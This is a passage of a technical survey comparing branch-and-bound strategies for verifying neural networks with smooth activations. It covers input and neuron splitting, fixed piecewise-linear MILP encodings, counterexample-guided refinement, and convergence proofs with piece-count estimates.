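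A user can also write a reduced-space problem for BARON, but this loses much of the benefit. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) explains that BARON reintroduces auxiliary variables when it builds its relaxations, so its subproblems remain larger. MAiNGO and EAGO, an open-source solver by Wilhelm and Stuber, instead build McCormick relaxations in the original variables.

### Later relaxations and GPU solvers

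In *Relaxation via Separable Estimators*, Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to McCormick relaxations. Their method bounds a function from below and above by sums of one-variable functions, which need not be convex. Such a sum is easy to minimize because each term can be minimized separately. They trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons on the same test function that Schweidtmann and Mitsos used. Over the full input range, the McCormick error was more than twice their method's error.

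Their relaxations took between 1,390 and 5,750 microseconds to compute, compared with 181 for a McCormick relaxation with its subgradient. They have not yet tested these relaxations in branch-and-bound, and the network they used was not smooth. The relaxations may not make the search faster, since the tighter ones in the 2025 study of joint neuron envelopes did not always do so.

Other researchers have tried to process more boxes per second. Alston (2026) lists EAGO as using a GPU since 2022 and MAiNGO since 2025, and lists BARON and SCIP as not using one. Gottlieb (2024) describes the EAGO group's method as, to the group's knowledge, the first deterministic global optimization algorithm designed for a GPU.

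*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two traditions. Its solver splits only the ranges of the problem's variables, as MAiNGO does, but uses linear bound propagation to bound many boxes at once. It adds the user's constraints to the bound with Lagrange multipliers, as *Beta-CROWN* does with split constraints, so it doesn't have to solve an LP for every box.

With a 180-second limit, GEAR solved 421 of 505 general nonlinear problems, compared with 401 for Gurobi, 364 for SCIP and 297 for BARON. It did best on problems with nested exponentials, logarithms or trigonometric functions and few constraints. It solved none of the problems with more than 1,000 variables.

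These results are encouraging for small smooth networks, whose formulas are also nested exponentials. But the benchmarks were not neural networks, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare GEAR with MAiNGO or EAGO. GEAR also takes a few seconds to start, and MAiNGO solved three of its four problems in less time than that.

### Splitting an input or splitting a neuron

An input split can tighten every neuron at once. In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. Splitting x₂ at 0 reduces the width of both intervals from 4 to 3 in each subproblem. Splitting the first pre-activation at 0 halves its interval but leaves the second at [−2, 2] in both subproblems.

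The advantage is clearest for the two cancelling neurons, tanh(x) − tanh(x) + m. Splitting x at 0 splits both neurons and raises the bound from m − 0.398 to m − 0.283. Each half of an input box is also a box, so bound propagation needs no multipliers to enforce the split.

For the test network with 47 neurons in one hidden layer, halving both input ranges produces four boxes and halves the width of all 47 pre-activation intervals in each box. Splitting every pre-activation once instead would divide the input square with 47 straight lines into as many as 1,129 regions.

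With few inputs, the solver can also use the ideal branching rule, since two inputs require only four trial bounds per decision. Zhou and colleagues call this smart branching. By default, GEAR instead uses a faster score, which multiplies the width of each variable's range by the size of that variable's coefficients in the linear bounds.

The advantage disappears when a network has thousands of inputs. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, halving every input range would produce 2^3072 boxes, more than 10^924. Halving only one range narrows a first-layer pre-activation interval by 0.016% if all inputs have equal ranges and equal weights. Splitting a neuron can halve that interval, however many inputs feed the neuron. But the search then has to choose among hundreds or thousands of neurons, and each split directly tightens the bounds of only one.

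The number of inputs matters more to this choice than the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary. Splitting five ranges is feasible, although each bound takes longer to compute in a larger network and may be loose until the boxes are very small.

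The competition tools reflect these trade-offs:

| Tool | What it splits |
|---|---|
| PyRAT | Inputs on smaller networks and problems, neurons on larger ReLU networks |
| CORA | Inputs and neurons simultaneously |
| Agate | Inputs |
| α,β-CROWN | Neurons and other nonlinear operations, through GenBaB |

PyRAT supports the sigmoid, but its developers mention neuron splitting only for ReLU, so its choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons may not apply to a large sigmoid network. CORA encloses the possible outputs in zonotopes, which are symmetric convex shapes that a GPU can propagate in batches. It also repeatedly narrows the part of the input region that could still violate the property.

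Splitting inputs is a sensible first choice for a smooth network with up to about ten inputs, but for images the verifier should split neurons. Many problems fall in between, such as the competition's power-system networks, which have between 22 and 402 inputs that can vary. Some of these networks contain sigmoids and trigonometric functions. If a few of the inputs account for most of the variation in the output, splitting their ranges first and then splitting neurons may work better than either method alone.

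## Fixed piecewise-linear bounds in MILP compared with splits made on demand

The methods so far choose their splits during the search, but a verifier can also make all of them beforehand. This static method divides every pre-activation interval into pieces and bounds the activation on each piece with straight lines. Binary variables indicate which piece contains each neuron's pre-activation value. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, which a standard solver can solve.

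### Encoding one sigmoid neuron

Take a sigmoid neuron with pre-activation z in [−2, 4] and output v, and cut the interval at 0 and 2. The curve is convex on the first piece and concave on the other two. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, bound a convex piece by its chord from above and by the tangent at its midpoint from below, and swap the two on a concave piece. Where the lines from neighbouring pieces meet a breakpoint at different heights, they keep the higher value for the upper bound and the lower value for the lower bound. For this neuron, with the bounds rounded outwards so that they stay valid, the heights are:

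| | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 0.120 | 0.535 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| Sigmoid | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Lower bound | 0.072 | 0.465 | 0.880 | 0.982 |

The encoding gives each breakpoint a weight λ and each piece a binary variable y:

- λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ = 1, with every λ ≥ 0
- z = −2λ₀ + 0λ₁ + 2λ₂ + 4λ₃
- y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1, with every y equal to 0 or 1
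- λ₀ ≤ y₁, λ₁ ≤ y₁ + y₂, λ₂ ≤ y₂ + y₃, λ₃ ≤ y₃
- v ≥ 0.072λ₀ + 0.465λ₁ + 0.880λ₂ + 0.982λ₃
- v ≤ 0.120λ₀ + 0.535λ₁ + 0.928λ₂ + 0.998λ₃

If y₂ = 1, the fourth line forces λ₀ and λ₃ to 0, so z lies between 0 and 2. At z = 1, λ₁ and λ₂ are both ½, and v must lie between 0.672 and 0.732, while the true value is 0.731.

The solver first lets the y variables take fractional values. It can then reach z = 1 by giving weight ½ to each end of the interval, which allows v to fall to 0.527. Branching on the y variables removes such combinations. The solver therefore still runs a branch-and-bound search that splits intervals, but it can split them only at the breakpoints the user chose.

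A ReLU verifier can also handle the pieces without these variables. The lower bound above, for example, equals

0.072 + 0.1965(z + 2) + 0.011·max(z, 0) − 0.1565·max(z − 2, 0).

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) proves that any continuous piecewise-linear function is a combination of ReLUs in this way. It replaces each activation with one such function plus an error variable with known bounds, so any ReLU verifier that accepts a bounded extra variable per neuron can verify the resulting network.

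### An approximation is not a bound

Without the error variable, a piecewise-linear approximation proves nothing about the original network, even if it is close to the curve, because the network's true values may not satisfy the approximate equations.

Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints*, a chapter of the solver's manual, gives an example in which a piecewise-linear approximation removes the only solution. The equations y = 2x − 1 and y = x² have one common solution, x = y = 1. If the approximation of x² has breakpoints at 0.9 and 1.1, its value at x = 1 is 1.01, and the solver reports that the problem has no solution. In verification, the missing solution could be the only counterexample, and the solver's result would be wrongly taken as proof that the property holds.

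Piecewise-linear bounds above and below the activation keep every true value feasible, so they cannot exclude a counterexample. Gurobi's piecewise-linear option can produce either an underestimate or an overestimate, and a sound model needs both for every neuron. Another way to get both bounds is to fit an approximation and then shift it. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends a fitted piecewise-linear function to an upper and a lower envelope, but uses them to derive single lines for bound propagation, not to build a MILP.

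### How many pieces a given accuracy takes

On a piece [a, b] of width w, the distance between a smooth function f and its chord is

|f(z) − chord(z)| = ½·|f″(ξ)|·(z − a)(b − z) for some ξ in the piece.

The product (z − a)(b − z) is at most w²/4. If |f″| never exceeds M, the error is therefore at most Mw²/8. The tangent at the midpoint has the same limit, which it approaches at the ends of the piece. To keep the error below d, each piece can be at most √(8d/M) wide, so an interval of width W needs about

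W·√(M/(8d)) pieces.

For x², the second derivative M is 2, so pieces of width 1 should have an error of 2/8 = 0.25, which matches the distance between the upper and lower bounds in Gurobi's manual.

The table applies the formula to the interval [−5, 5] with d = 0.001. Even spacing uses more pieces than necessary where the curve is nearly straight. The last column gives an estimate of the number needed if pieces are narrower where the curve bends more, calculated by integrating √(|f″(z)|/(8d)) over the interval.

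| Activation | M | Pieces, evenly spaced | Pieces, best spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.096 | 35 | about 24 |
| Tanh | 0.770 | 99 | about 38 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 100 | about 32 |

With even spacing, a 4×100 network needs 10,500 binary variables for sigmoid and 29,700 for tanh, while a ReLU network of the same size needs at most 300, one per hidden neuron. The sigmoid and tanh counts fall in proportion to the width of the intervals. If a small perturbation keeps every interval to a width of 2, seven pieces per sigmoid neuron are enough, which takes 2,100 binary variables.

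The error of a piecewise-linear bound shrinks with the square of the piece width, so halving the error takes only 1.41 times as many pieces. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) encloses sigmoid and GELU between upper and lower step functions, whose error shrinks only in proportion to the step width. The slope of the sigmoid reaches ¼, so keeping the gap between the step functions to 0.001 on [−5, 5] with equal steps would take 2,500 steps per neuron.

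But d is the error in one neuron, and later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add the results. If 100 neurons feed h with weights of size 1, an error of 0.001 in each can shift the bound by 0.1.

### Fairness certificates from fixed pieces

Benussi and colleagues use the static method to certify individual fairness, the requirement that a network treat similar people similarly. Given a similarity measure and a threshold ε, their MILP contains two copies of the network, one for each of two people within ε of each other, and maximizes the difference between the outputs. Its optimum, δ*, is at least as large as the true maximum difference, so the network is certifiably fair for any output tolerance of δ* or more.

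Fixed piecewise-linear bounds suit this problem better than they suit image robustness. Both people can be anywhere in the input space, so the pre-activation intervals are wide and the same for every query. Even a ReLU classifier needs bounds on a smooth curve here, because its final sigmoid affects the difference between the two probabilities. A robustness verifier can usually drop that sigmoid because it does not change the predicted class.

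The experiments used four public datasets on income, payment defaults, credit risk and violent crime. The networks had one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and the solver had 180 seconds per problem. Stopping early is safe because a MILP solver maintains a valid upper bound on the optimum throughout. In tests with other time limits, δ* improved most in the first 200 seconds. Benussi and colleagues also obtained nontrivial bounds for networks with two hidden layers of up to 2,048 neurons each. However, δ* rose with network size, probably because the solver ran out of time.

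They first certified networks trained without sensitive features such as sex or race. At ε = 0.25, δ* was above 0.5 for every network, and they conclude that similar people could receive different classifications. But δ* is an upper bound, so a high value may come from loose bounds or an unfinished search. Confirming the unfairness would require running the real network on the two people the solver found.

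They then put the MILP inside the training loop to find the worst-treated similar person for each training example. On networks with more than one hidden layer, this reduced δ* by an average factor of 27,739 compared with SenSR, a training method that searches for such people by gradient steps. A few networks with δ* near 0 could dominate such an average. Training took about three hours on average and up to 12, compared with seconds for SenSR.

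Benussi and colleagues use 32 pieces per sigmoid and give the maximum error on [−5, 5] as about 0.00001, but the formula gives 0.0012 with even spacing and about 0.0005 with the best possible spacing. An error of 0.00001 would take more than 200 pieces. The certificates remain valid, because soundness only requires the bounds to enclose the curve, but they are looser than the quoted error suggests.

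### Refining only where a counterexample is false

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, start from loose bounds and add pieces only after a failed proof. They adapt counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique from software and hardware verification. The loop has four steps:

1. Bound every sigmoid by one line above and one below, as DeepPoly and CROWN do.
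2. Run a verifier for piecewise-linear networks on the result. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample with a value for every variable. Compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true output at the same pre-activation. If they all agree, the counterexample is real.
4. Where they disagree, add a bound that excludes the false value, and return to step 2.

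Suppose a neuron has pre-activation p in the counterexample and a false output q below the true value S(p). The new lower bound consists of two line segments that meet on the curve:

v ≥ S(p) + β(z − p) for z ≤ p, and v ≥ S(p) + γ(z − p) for z > p.

Wu and colleagues give formulas for the slopes β and γ that depend on where p and the ends of the interval lie relative to the inflection point. If the curve is concave on the whole interval, both segments are chords. If it is convex, both segments lie on the tangent at p, so one straight line is enough. The rule for false values above the curve is symmetric.

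In the earlier example of tanh on [0, 2], no single line can exclude the false solution z = 1, v = 0.6. The new lower bound has slope 0.762 to the left of z = 1 and 0.202 to the right. It excludes the false solution because it meets the curve at z = 1, where v = 0.762. An LP cannot express this bound because it is concave, so the verifier may have to treat the two sides as separate cases. The refinement is therefore a split at z = 1, a point taken from the counterexample instead of a table.

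One new bound is enough to exclude a false counterexample, but adding only one per round would make progress slow. Wu and colleagues allow up to 30 in the first round and double the limit each round after that. The best setting varied between problems. Of ten MNIST problems, they solved all ten with this setting, but only seven with a starting limit of 50 that grew by half each round.

### What refinement gained

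The main experiments concern image changes that no simple formula describes, such as fog. Wu and colleagues train a generator network that alters an image according to a short list of numbers, attach it to a classifier, and verify the combined network. All the sigmoids are in the generator's output layer, one for each pixel value (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10). The other hidden neurons are ReLUs. The verifier, Marabou, tries to prove that the class stays the same whenever the list's norm is at most δ. Wu and colleagues raise δ in steps of 0.02 until Marabou fails to prove this within 20 minutes.

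The table averages the largest certified δ over six pairs of generators and classifiers, each tested on 100 sheared MNIST digits.

| Bounds on each sigmoid | Average certified δ |
|---|---|
| One line on each side, no search | 0.091 |
| One line on each side, search over the ReLUs | 0.124 |
| Two segments on each side from the start | 0.120 |
| Three segments on each side from the start | 0.118 |
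| One line on each side, then refinement | 0.136 |

On five of the six pairs, adding pieces in advance gave worse results than keeping one line per side. The extra segments tighten the bounds, but they give Marabou up to 784 more curves to divide into cases, and most of that work is unnecessary. Refinement usually needed only one or two rounds on these problems. Two full rounds add at most 90 new bounds, while bounding every sigmoid from both sides in advance takes 1,568.

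Across all ten pairs, including four tested on CIFAR-10 images with fog, refinement raised the certified δ by about 5% to 13% over the search with fixed lines. Refinement took longer, averaging 58 to 192 seconds compared with 8 to 76 seconds for the fixed-line search.

Wu and colleagues also added refinement to PRIMA on ordinary robustness problems, which raised the number of MNIST images verified on three sigmoid networks from 52 to 65, from 65 to 75 and from 56 to 63. The gain on a fourth network was much larger, but Shi and colleagues dispute that result. α,β-CROWN alone proved 29 of 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition, and running refinement on the remaining problems proved one more.

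These results favour refinement over using a few fixed segments in Marabou. They do not include a comparison of refinement with a commercial MILP solver using 32 pieces per neuron, which is closer to what Benussi and colleagues use.

### Choosing between fixed pieces and splits on demand

Fixed pieces leave an error that remains even when the MILP is solved to its exact optimum. If the pieces can shift h by at most E, that optimum lies between p* − E and p*. A positive optimum proves the property, and an optimum below −E means a counterexample exists. If the optimum falls between −E and 0, the user can test the input that the solver found. If that input is not a real counterexample, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

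For the two cancelling tanh neurons on [−2, 2], 14 equal pieces leave a gap of up to about 0.008 between the bounds, so the best provable bound is about m − 0.008. If m is 0.005, the MILP cannot prove the property even when the solver finishes. Eighteen pieces would be enough, but the user learns this only after the first attempt fails. A search that splits on demand can split again when the bound is too loose.

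Fixed pieces do have an advantage in how solvers share information. In an earlier example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5 could not both hold for inputs between −1 and 1. If the breakpoints include 0 for the first neuron and −1.5 for the second, binary variables a and b can stand for the two conditions, and the cut

a + b ≤ 1

excludes the combination everywhere in the search tree. GenBaB finds such contradictions through its multipliers, one subproblem at a time, and may have to rediscover them in other branches. Splitting on demand does not rule out shared cuts, however. For ReLU networks, *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves that fixing a ReLU's binary variable has the same effect as narrowing its interval, and infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. With smooth activations, a cut of this kind helps another branch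 only if that branch splits at compatible points.

How much a verifier can reuse depends on the queries. Benussi and colleagues bound every neuron over the whole input space, so the same pieces serve every pair of people and every ε. For image robustness, each image produces new intervals, so the verifier must either build new pieces or use pieces that cover a wide range, most of which a given image never reaches. Wu and colleagues derive their refinements from particular counterexamples, so their verifier starts again with one line per side for each new image. Shi and colleagues reuse only a table of split points, but the table works for any image, so reusing it takes almost no computation.

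The static method is most attractive when a problem contains few smooth functions. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) verifies ReLU networks that control physical systems, and encloses the system's nonlinear equations in optimally tight piecewise-linear bounds that a ReLU verifier can process. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) also bounds the system's equations in advance, and encodes both them and the network as MILPs. When there are only a few equations, each can be bounded with many pieces. This is usually impractical for a network with hundreds of sigmoid neurons, so splitting on demand is the better default there.

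### Gurobi's move away from fixed pieces

General-purpose solvers have also moved from fixed approximations towards splitting on demand. Before version 11.0, Gurobi replaced functions such as the exponential and the sigmoid with fixed piecewise-linear approximations before the search began. By default, it chose the number of pieces based mainly on how many such functions the model contained, rather than on the approximation error. Version 11.0, released in November 2023, added an option to handle these functions by spatial branch-and-bound. Version 12.0 made this the default a year later and added support for formulas that combine several functions and variables. Since version 13.0, Gurobi has discouraged using the older interface that offers fixed pieces.

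Gurobi's *Student Enrollment and Non-Linear options* solves a model with 100 sigmoid-type constraints. The fixed piecewise-linear approximation produces warnings that the solution significantly violates the true function, and the example then switches to exact treatment by spatial branch-and-bound. According to the manual, spatial branch-and-bound is usually better when accuracy matters, but its search tree can be considerably larger, and fixed pieces may be faster when a rough answer is enough.

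The current interface has built-in sigmoid and tanh functions, so users don't have to write them with the exponential formulas that slowed BARON. Like SCIP 8, it has no error function, so users still have to approximate GELU.

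## Why the search reaches any accuracy but may not finish

A search that splits on demand has no fixed error, because it can cut any interval again. Whether it finishes depends on how far the worst-case margin p* is from 0 and on how the search chooses subproblems, neurons and cuts.

### What epsilon-completeness guarantees

At any point in the search, let L be the lowest bound among the open subproblems and U the lowest value of h found at an actual input. While any subproblem is open, L is at most 0 and p* lies between L and U. A search is epsilon-complete if, for every ε > 0, it stops after finitely many steps with one of these results:

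- a proof that p* > 0, when no subproblem is left open
- a counterexample, when U ≤ 0
- the finding that p* is within ε of 0, when U − L ≤ ε.

Here ε is a tolerance on the margin, not the size of a perturbation. The last result is valid because L ≤ 0 < U at that point, so L and U are both within ε of 0.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) uses a version with only two results. Its verifier, Charon, splits the input region and stops as soon as it finds a δ-counterexample, an input with h(x) ≤ δ for some small δ > 0. The margin h(x) at this input may still be positive, so the user has to check its sign. Charon can also stop this way on a true property that a longer search would have proved.

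### Why the bounds meet

A search that splits neurons and always picks the open subproblem with the lowest bound is epsilon-complete. The proof has four steps.

1. Narrow intervals have small relaxation gaps. If the activation's second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, the curve stays within Mw²/8 of its chord on an interval of width w. Two lines parallel to the chord therefore enclose it with a gap of Mw²/4.
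2. Small gaps cause only a small error in the bound. Suppose every gap in a subproblem is at most g, and the relaxed network reaches its minimum at the input x̂. Run the real network on x̂. Its first-layer outputs differ from the relaxed ones by at most g. Each later layer multiplies the difference by its weights and slopes, then adds at most g. The two values of h therefore differ by at most Kg, where K depends only on the network.
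3. Finitely many cuts make every interval narrow. If each cut leaves at most a fraction λ < 1 of the width on either side, k cuts shrink an interval of width W to at most λ^k·W. With n neurons, no path in the search tree needs more than nk cuts, so the tree has at most 2^(nk) final subproblems.
4. Choose the target width so that Kg ≤ ε. Unless the search stops earlier, it must at some point pick a subproblem whose intervals are all that narrow. This subproblem's bound is L, and testing x̂ gives U ≤ L + Kg ≤ L + ε.

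For searches that split inputs, Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani (2003), in *Branch and Bound Methods*, prove that the search reaches any accuracy and give an explicit limit on the number of cuts needed. After many cuts, at least one box must have a small volume. Because the search always cuts the longest side, boxes never become long and thin, so this box is small in every direction. Its parent was nearly as small and had the lowest lower bound when the search cut it, so U and L were already close.

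Suppose each input ranges over [−1, 1] and the bounds come within ε of each other on any box up to 0.04 wide. The proof then gives a limit of 200^d cuts for d inputs, which is 40,000 for two inputs and about 10²³ for ten. Real searches can need far fewer. On a control problem with five variables, Boyd and colleagues needed about 1,000 cuts to bring the bounds within 0.0155 of each other and about 1,000 more to reach 0.001.

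Horst and Tuy's textbook on global optimization gives a more general theorem. It requires the bounds to become exact along every infinite sequence of nested subproblems, and the search to keep returning to a subproblem with the lowest bound. Puranik and Sahinidis (2017) note in *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* that branch-and-bound finds the exact optimum in finitely many steps only in special cases.

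### Positive, negative and zero margins

If p* is not 0, the search stops even without a tolerance. When p* > 0, U is at least p*, so L is positive once the bounds are less than p* apart, and no subproblem stays open. When p* < 0, L is at most p*, so U is negative once the bounds are less than |p*| apart, and the input that gives U is a counterexample.

If p* = 0, L can never rise above 0, and U reaches 0 only if the search happens to test an exact minimizer. Consider the GELU network

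h(x) = GELU(3x − 1) + GELU(1 − 3x), with x in [0, 1].

The function h is 0 at x = 1/3 and positive everywhere else, so the property h > 0 fails only at that input. A search that repeatedly halves the range and tests the centre of each piece tries only fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, such as 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, so it never tries 1/3. After 20 halvings it has found a value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is still positive, and the piece that contains 1/3 stays open.

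With ReLU in place of GELU, h is |3x − 1|. One split at 3x − 1 = 0 produces two LPs, and in exact arithmetic the minimum of each is 0, at x = 1/3.

An exact method can sometimes give an answer when this search would run forever. *Verisig* proves that an algorithm can always decide the exact verification question for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their parameters. For deeper networks, it proves only that the question can be decided to within a tolerance.

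### What fails when a premise is missing

The proof depends on six premises, and dropping any one of them can stop the search from converging.

**Vanishing gaps.** Fixed pieces break this premise, because their error remains however long the search runs.

Without **enforced split constraints**, finer cuts can make a bound worse. In the earlier example of tanh(x) + 0.1 on the branch x ≥ 0, ignoring the constraint gave a bound of −0.864 with the chord for [0, 2]. The chord for [0, 0.1] is steeper and gives −1.893, so the search never verifies the piece next to 0.

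The search can reach any accuracy only if it neglects no neuron's interval. If it leaves the interval of the second of the two cancelling tanh neurons at [−2, 2], the bound stays at m − 0.398 however finely it splits the first neuron's interval.

Suppose the first cut removes a quarter of an interval from one end, the second a ninth of what is left, the third a sixteenth, and so on. Even after infinitely many cuts, half of the original width remains. *Optimization and Abstraction* assumes that each cut shrinks the region's diameter by a fixed factor and suggests ensuring this by keeping the cut off the boundary, but the cuts above all avoid the boundary and still violate the assumption. Even exact halving violates it if every cut shortens the same side of a square, because the other side keeps its full length.

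**Returning to the lowest bound.** A depth-first search always splits the newest subproblem. Suppose the left half of the input range has a minimum of exactly 0 that no tested input reaches, as in the GELU example, and the right half contains inputs with h = −0.1. If the search starts on the left, it keeps splitting that half forever and never finds the counterexamples on the right.

When p* < 0, a search that doesn't test inputs can bring L arbitrarily close to p*, but a negative lower bound never proves a violation. The choice of test input also matters, because in bound propagation the corner of the input box where the final linear bound is lowest may violate the split constraints, so it may not be the x̂ in the proof.

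The table compares the tools with these premises, ignoring rounding.

| Premise | GenBaB | SCIP and Couenne | MAiNGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps vanish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split constraints enforced | Through tuned multipliers | In the LP | Each half is a smaller input box |
| No wide interval neglected | Not guaranteed | Down to the feasibility tolerance | Cuts the longest side |
| Cuts away from the ends | Table point or midpoint | Near the middle | Midpoint |
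| Lowest bound revisited | Order not specified | Depends on the settings | Always |
| Inputs tested | Not in the published loop | Local search | Local search |

SCIP and Couenne split variables whose equations the LP solution violates. A neuron with a very narrow interval cannot violate its equation by more than the tolerance, so the solver must eventually split other neurons. Schweidtmann and Mitsos specify that the solver takes the box with the lowest bound and splits its longest side, as the proof for input boxes requires.

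Shi and colleagues do not specify the order in which GenBaB processes subproblems, and its loop stops only when none are left or time runs out. They search for counterexamples with a separate attack. GenBaB's branching heuristic ranks neurons by estimated gain, so it is not guaranteed to return to a neuron it has passed over. The multipliers must also get close enough to their best values as the intervals shrink, and a fixed number of gradient steps does not ensure this.

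GenBaB can still perform well on benchmarks, where the time limit ends the search long before convergence matters. To guarantee convergence, a developer could have GenBaB pick the subproblem with the lowest bound every few rounds, split it where the relaxation gap is widest, and test an input.

### Counting pieces for the cancelling neurons

The cancelling example, h = tanh(x) − tanh(x) + m with x in [−2, 2], shows how the work grows as the margin m shrinks. Cutting x into equal pieces of width w cuts both neurons' intervals at once. For tanh, M is 0.770, so on each piece the envelopes are at most

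0.770w²/8 = 0.0962w²

apart. The bound is above 0 if this is less than m, which means that w must be below about 3.2√m. Margins of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001 therefore take about 4, 40 and 400 pieces. Longer pieces where tanh is nearly straight would save about a quarter of them at the two smaller margins. A binary search that ends with 400 pieces has computed bounds for 799 subproblems, counting those it split along the way.

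When m = 0, no number of pieces is enough for a proof. A test that finds an input with h = 0 refutes the strict property h > 0. The property h ≥ 0 is true, but this search can neither prove nor refute it.

Zero margins of this kind arise in practice when a property compares two copies of a network. Suppose a bank wants to prove that a higher income never lowers a credit score. The difference between the two copies' scores is 0 whenever all their inputs match, so its minimum cannot be positive. The neurons in the two copies also cancel at those inputs, as in the earlier example.

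If both neurons use ReLU, the bound before splitting is m − 1. Splitting x once at 0 makes both neurons linear on each side, so the bound on each side is exactly m. The search therefore finishes for every margin, including 0.

When a network contains k cancelling pairs with independent inputs, their errors add up, so the pieces must be narrower than about 3.2√(m/k). The search must also cover every combination of pieces, so the counts multiply. The table uses m = 0.1.

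| Pairs | Pieces per input | Boxes with tanh | Boxes with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 59,049 | 32 |
| 10 | 13 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1,024 |

The counts in both columns grow exponentially, but the base is much larger for tanh and rises as m falls. Uneven pieces would lower the tanh counts, but they would still grow exponentially. A verifier that detected that the ten pairs are independent could bound each one separately, using a total of 130 pieces.

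### A worst-case bound for sums of sigmoids

In *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, Udell and Boyd (2014) prove an explicit limit on the work the search needs for a class of problems that includes sigmoid and tanh networks with one hidden layer. They maximize a sum of S-shaped functions, each of its own variable, over a convex set. Minimizing h is the same as maximizing −h, and since −tanh(z) = tanh(−z), changing the sign of some variables makes every term S-shaped.

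The search splits the variable with the largest error at the solution of the relaxed problem. It needs no separate rule to keep cuts away from the left end of an interval, because the concave envelope is exact there and its error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that end. A point with a large error therefore cannot be close to the left end.

Suppose function i has its inflection point at z_i, inside an interval that starts at l_i. Let s_i be the difference between its slopes at these two points. To reach accuracy ε with n functions, the search needs at most

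∏ (⌊n·s_i·(z_i − l_i)/ε⌋ + 1)

final subproblems, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Counting the subproblems it splits on the way roughly doubles this.

For tanh on [−2, 2], s_i(z_i − l_i) is 1.859. With two neurons and ε = 0.001, the limit is 3,718², or about 14 million, although the cancelling pair needs only 40 pieces at that margin. The formula overestimates because it treats the error as proportional to the interval's width rather than to its square. It also counts every pair of intervals, although the neurons' shared input rules out most of them. With 300 neurons and ε = 0.1, the limit exceeds 10¹¹⁰⁰, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations for 300 ReLUs.

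Udell and Boyd's problems were far easier. An auction problem with 36 variables took 17 subproblems to come within 0.01 of the optimum. Problems with 100 to 500 variables took two subproblems on average, though with a looser tolerance that grew with the number of variables. These problems have very few constraints besides the limits on each variable, which helps because the error of the first relaxation is at most the sum of the largest relaxation gaps, counting as many gaps as there are constraints. A network adds an equation for every neuron, so this bound gives no comparable advantage in verification.

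A better search is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case, because the verification problem stays NP-complete even when a tolerance is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite a proof of this for all Lipschitz continuous activations.

### Why boxes cluster near a minimizer

The number of pieces depends on how fast the bounds improve and on the shape of h near its minimum. A bounding method has convergence order γ if its error on a box of width w is at most τw^γ, for some constant τ. Interval arithmetic has order 1. McCormick relaxations, which Bompadre and Mitsos analysed in 2012, have order 2. *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) describes order 1 as necessary for the search to finish and order 2 as critical for efficiency.

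The cancelling pair is an extreme case because h is flat, so every input is a minimizer. Adding the term (x − 0.66)² to h gives it a single minimizer, at a point where tanh bends strongly. If the solver bounds this term exactly, the search can use wider pieces away from 0.66, where h is larger. The table gives the approximate number of pieces for each version.

| Shape of h | Bounds on tanh | m = 0.1 | m = 0.001 | m = 0.00001 |
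|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Interval arithmetic | 40 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Flat | Envelopes | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Single minimizer | Interval arithmetic | 12 | 105 | 1,000 |
| Single minimizer | Envelopes | 4 | 7 | 10 |

With envelopes and a single minimizer, dividing the margin by 100 adds only three pieces. This agrees with *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), which states that the work for a tolerance ε is generally proportional to log(1/ε) for methods of order 2 and polynomial in 1/ε for methods of order 1. In verification, a positive margin serves as the tolerance, because the search can stop once its error is smaller than the margin.

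With interval arithmetic at m = 0.001, about half of the 105 pieces lie within 0.032 of the minimizer, a region that covers less than 2% of the input range. Du and Kearfott analysed this clustering for several variables in 1994. The value of h stays close to m within about √m of the minimizer, but order-1 bounds need boxes about as narrow as m there. Covering that region takes on the order of 1/√m boxes with one input and (1/√m)^d with d inputs.

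Order-2 bounds need boxes of width proportional to √m, so the number of boxes in the region does not grow as m shrinks. The number can still be large. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton later showed that it depends on the constant τ, and that clustering disappears if τ is small enough. In the example, the region is 2√m wide, so one central piece 3.2√m wide covers it. If the cancelling neurons had output weights of 100 and −100, τ would be 100 times as large and the region would need seven pieces. By the same reasoning, a network with ten inputs could need 7¹⁰ boxes, or about 280 million.

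### Tolerances and rounding

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but solvers work with tolerances and rounded numbers.

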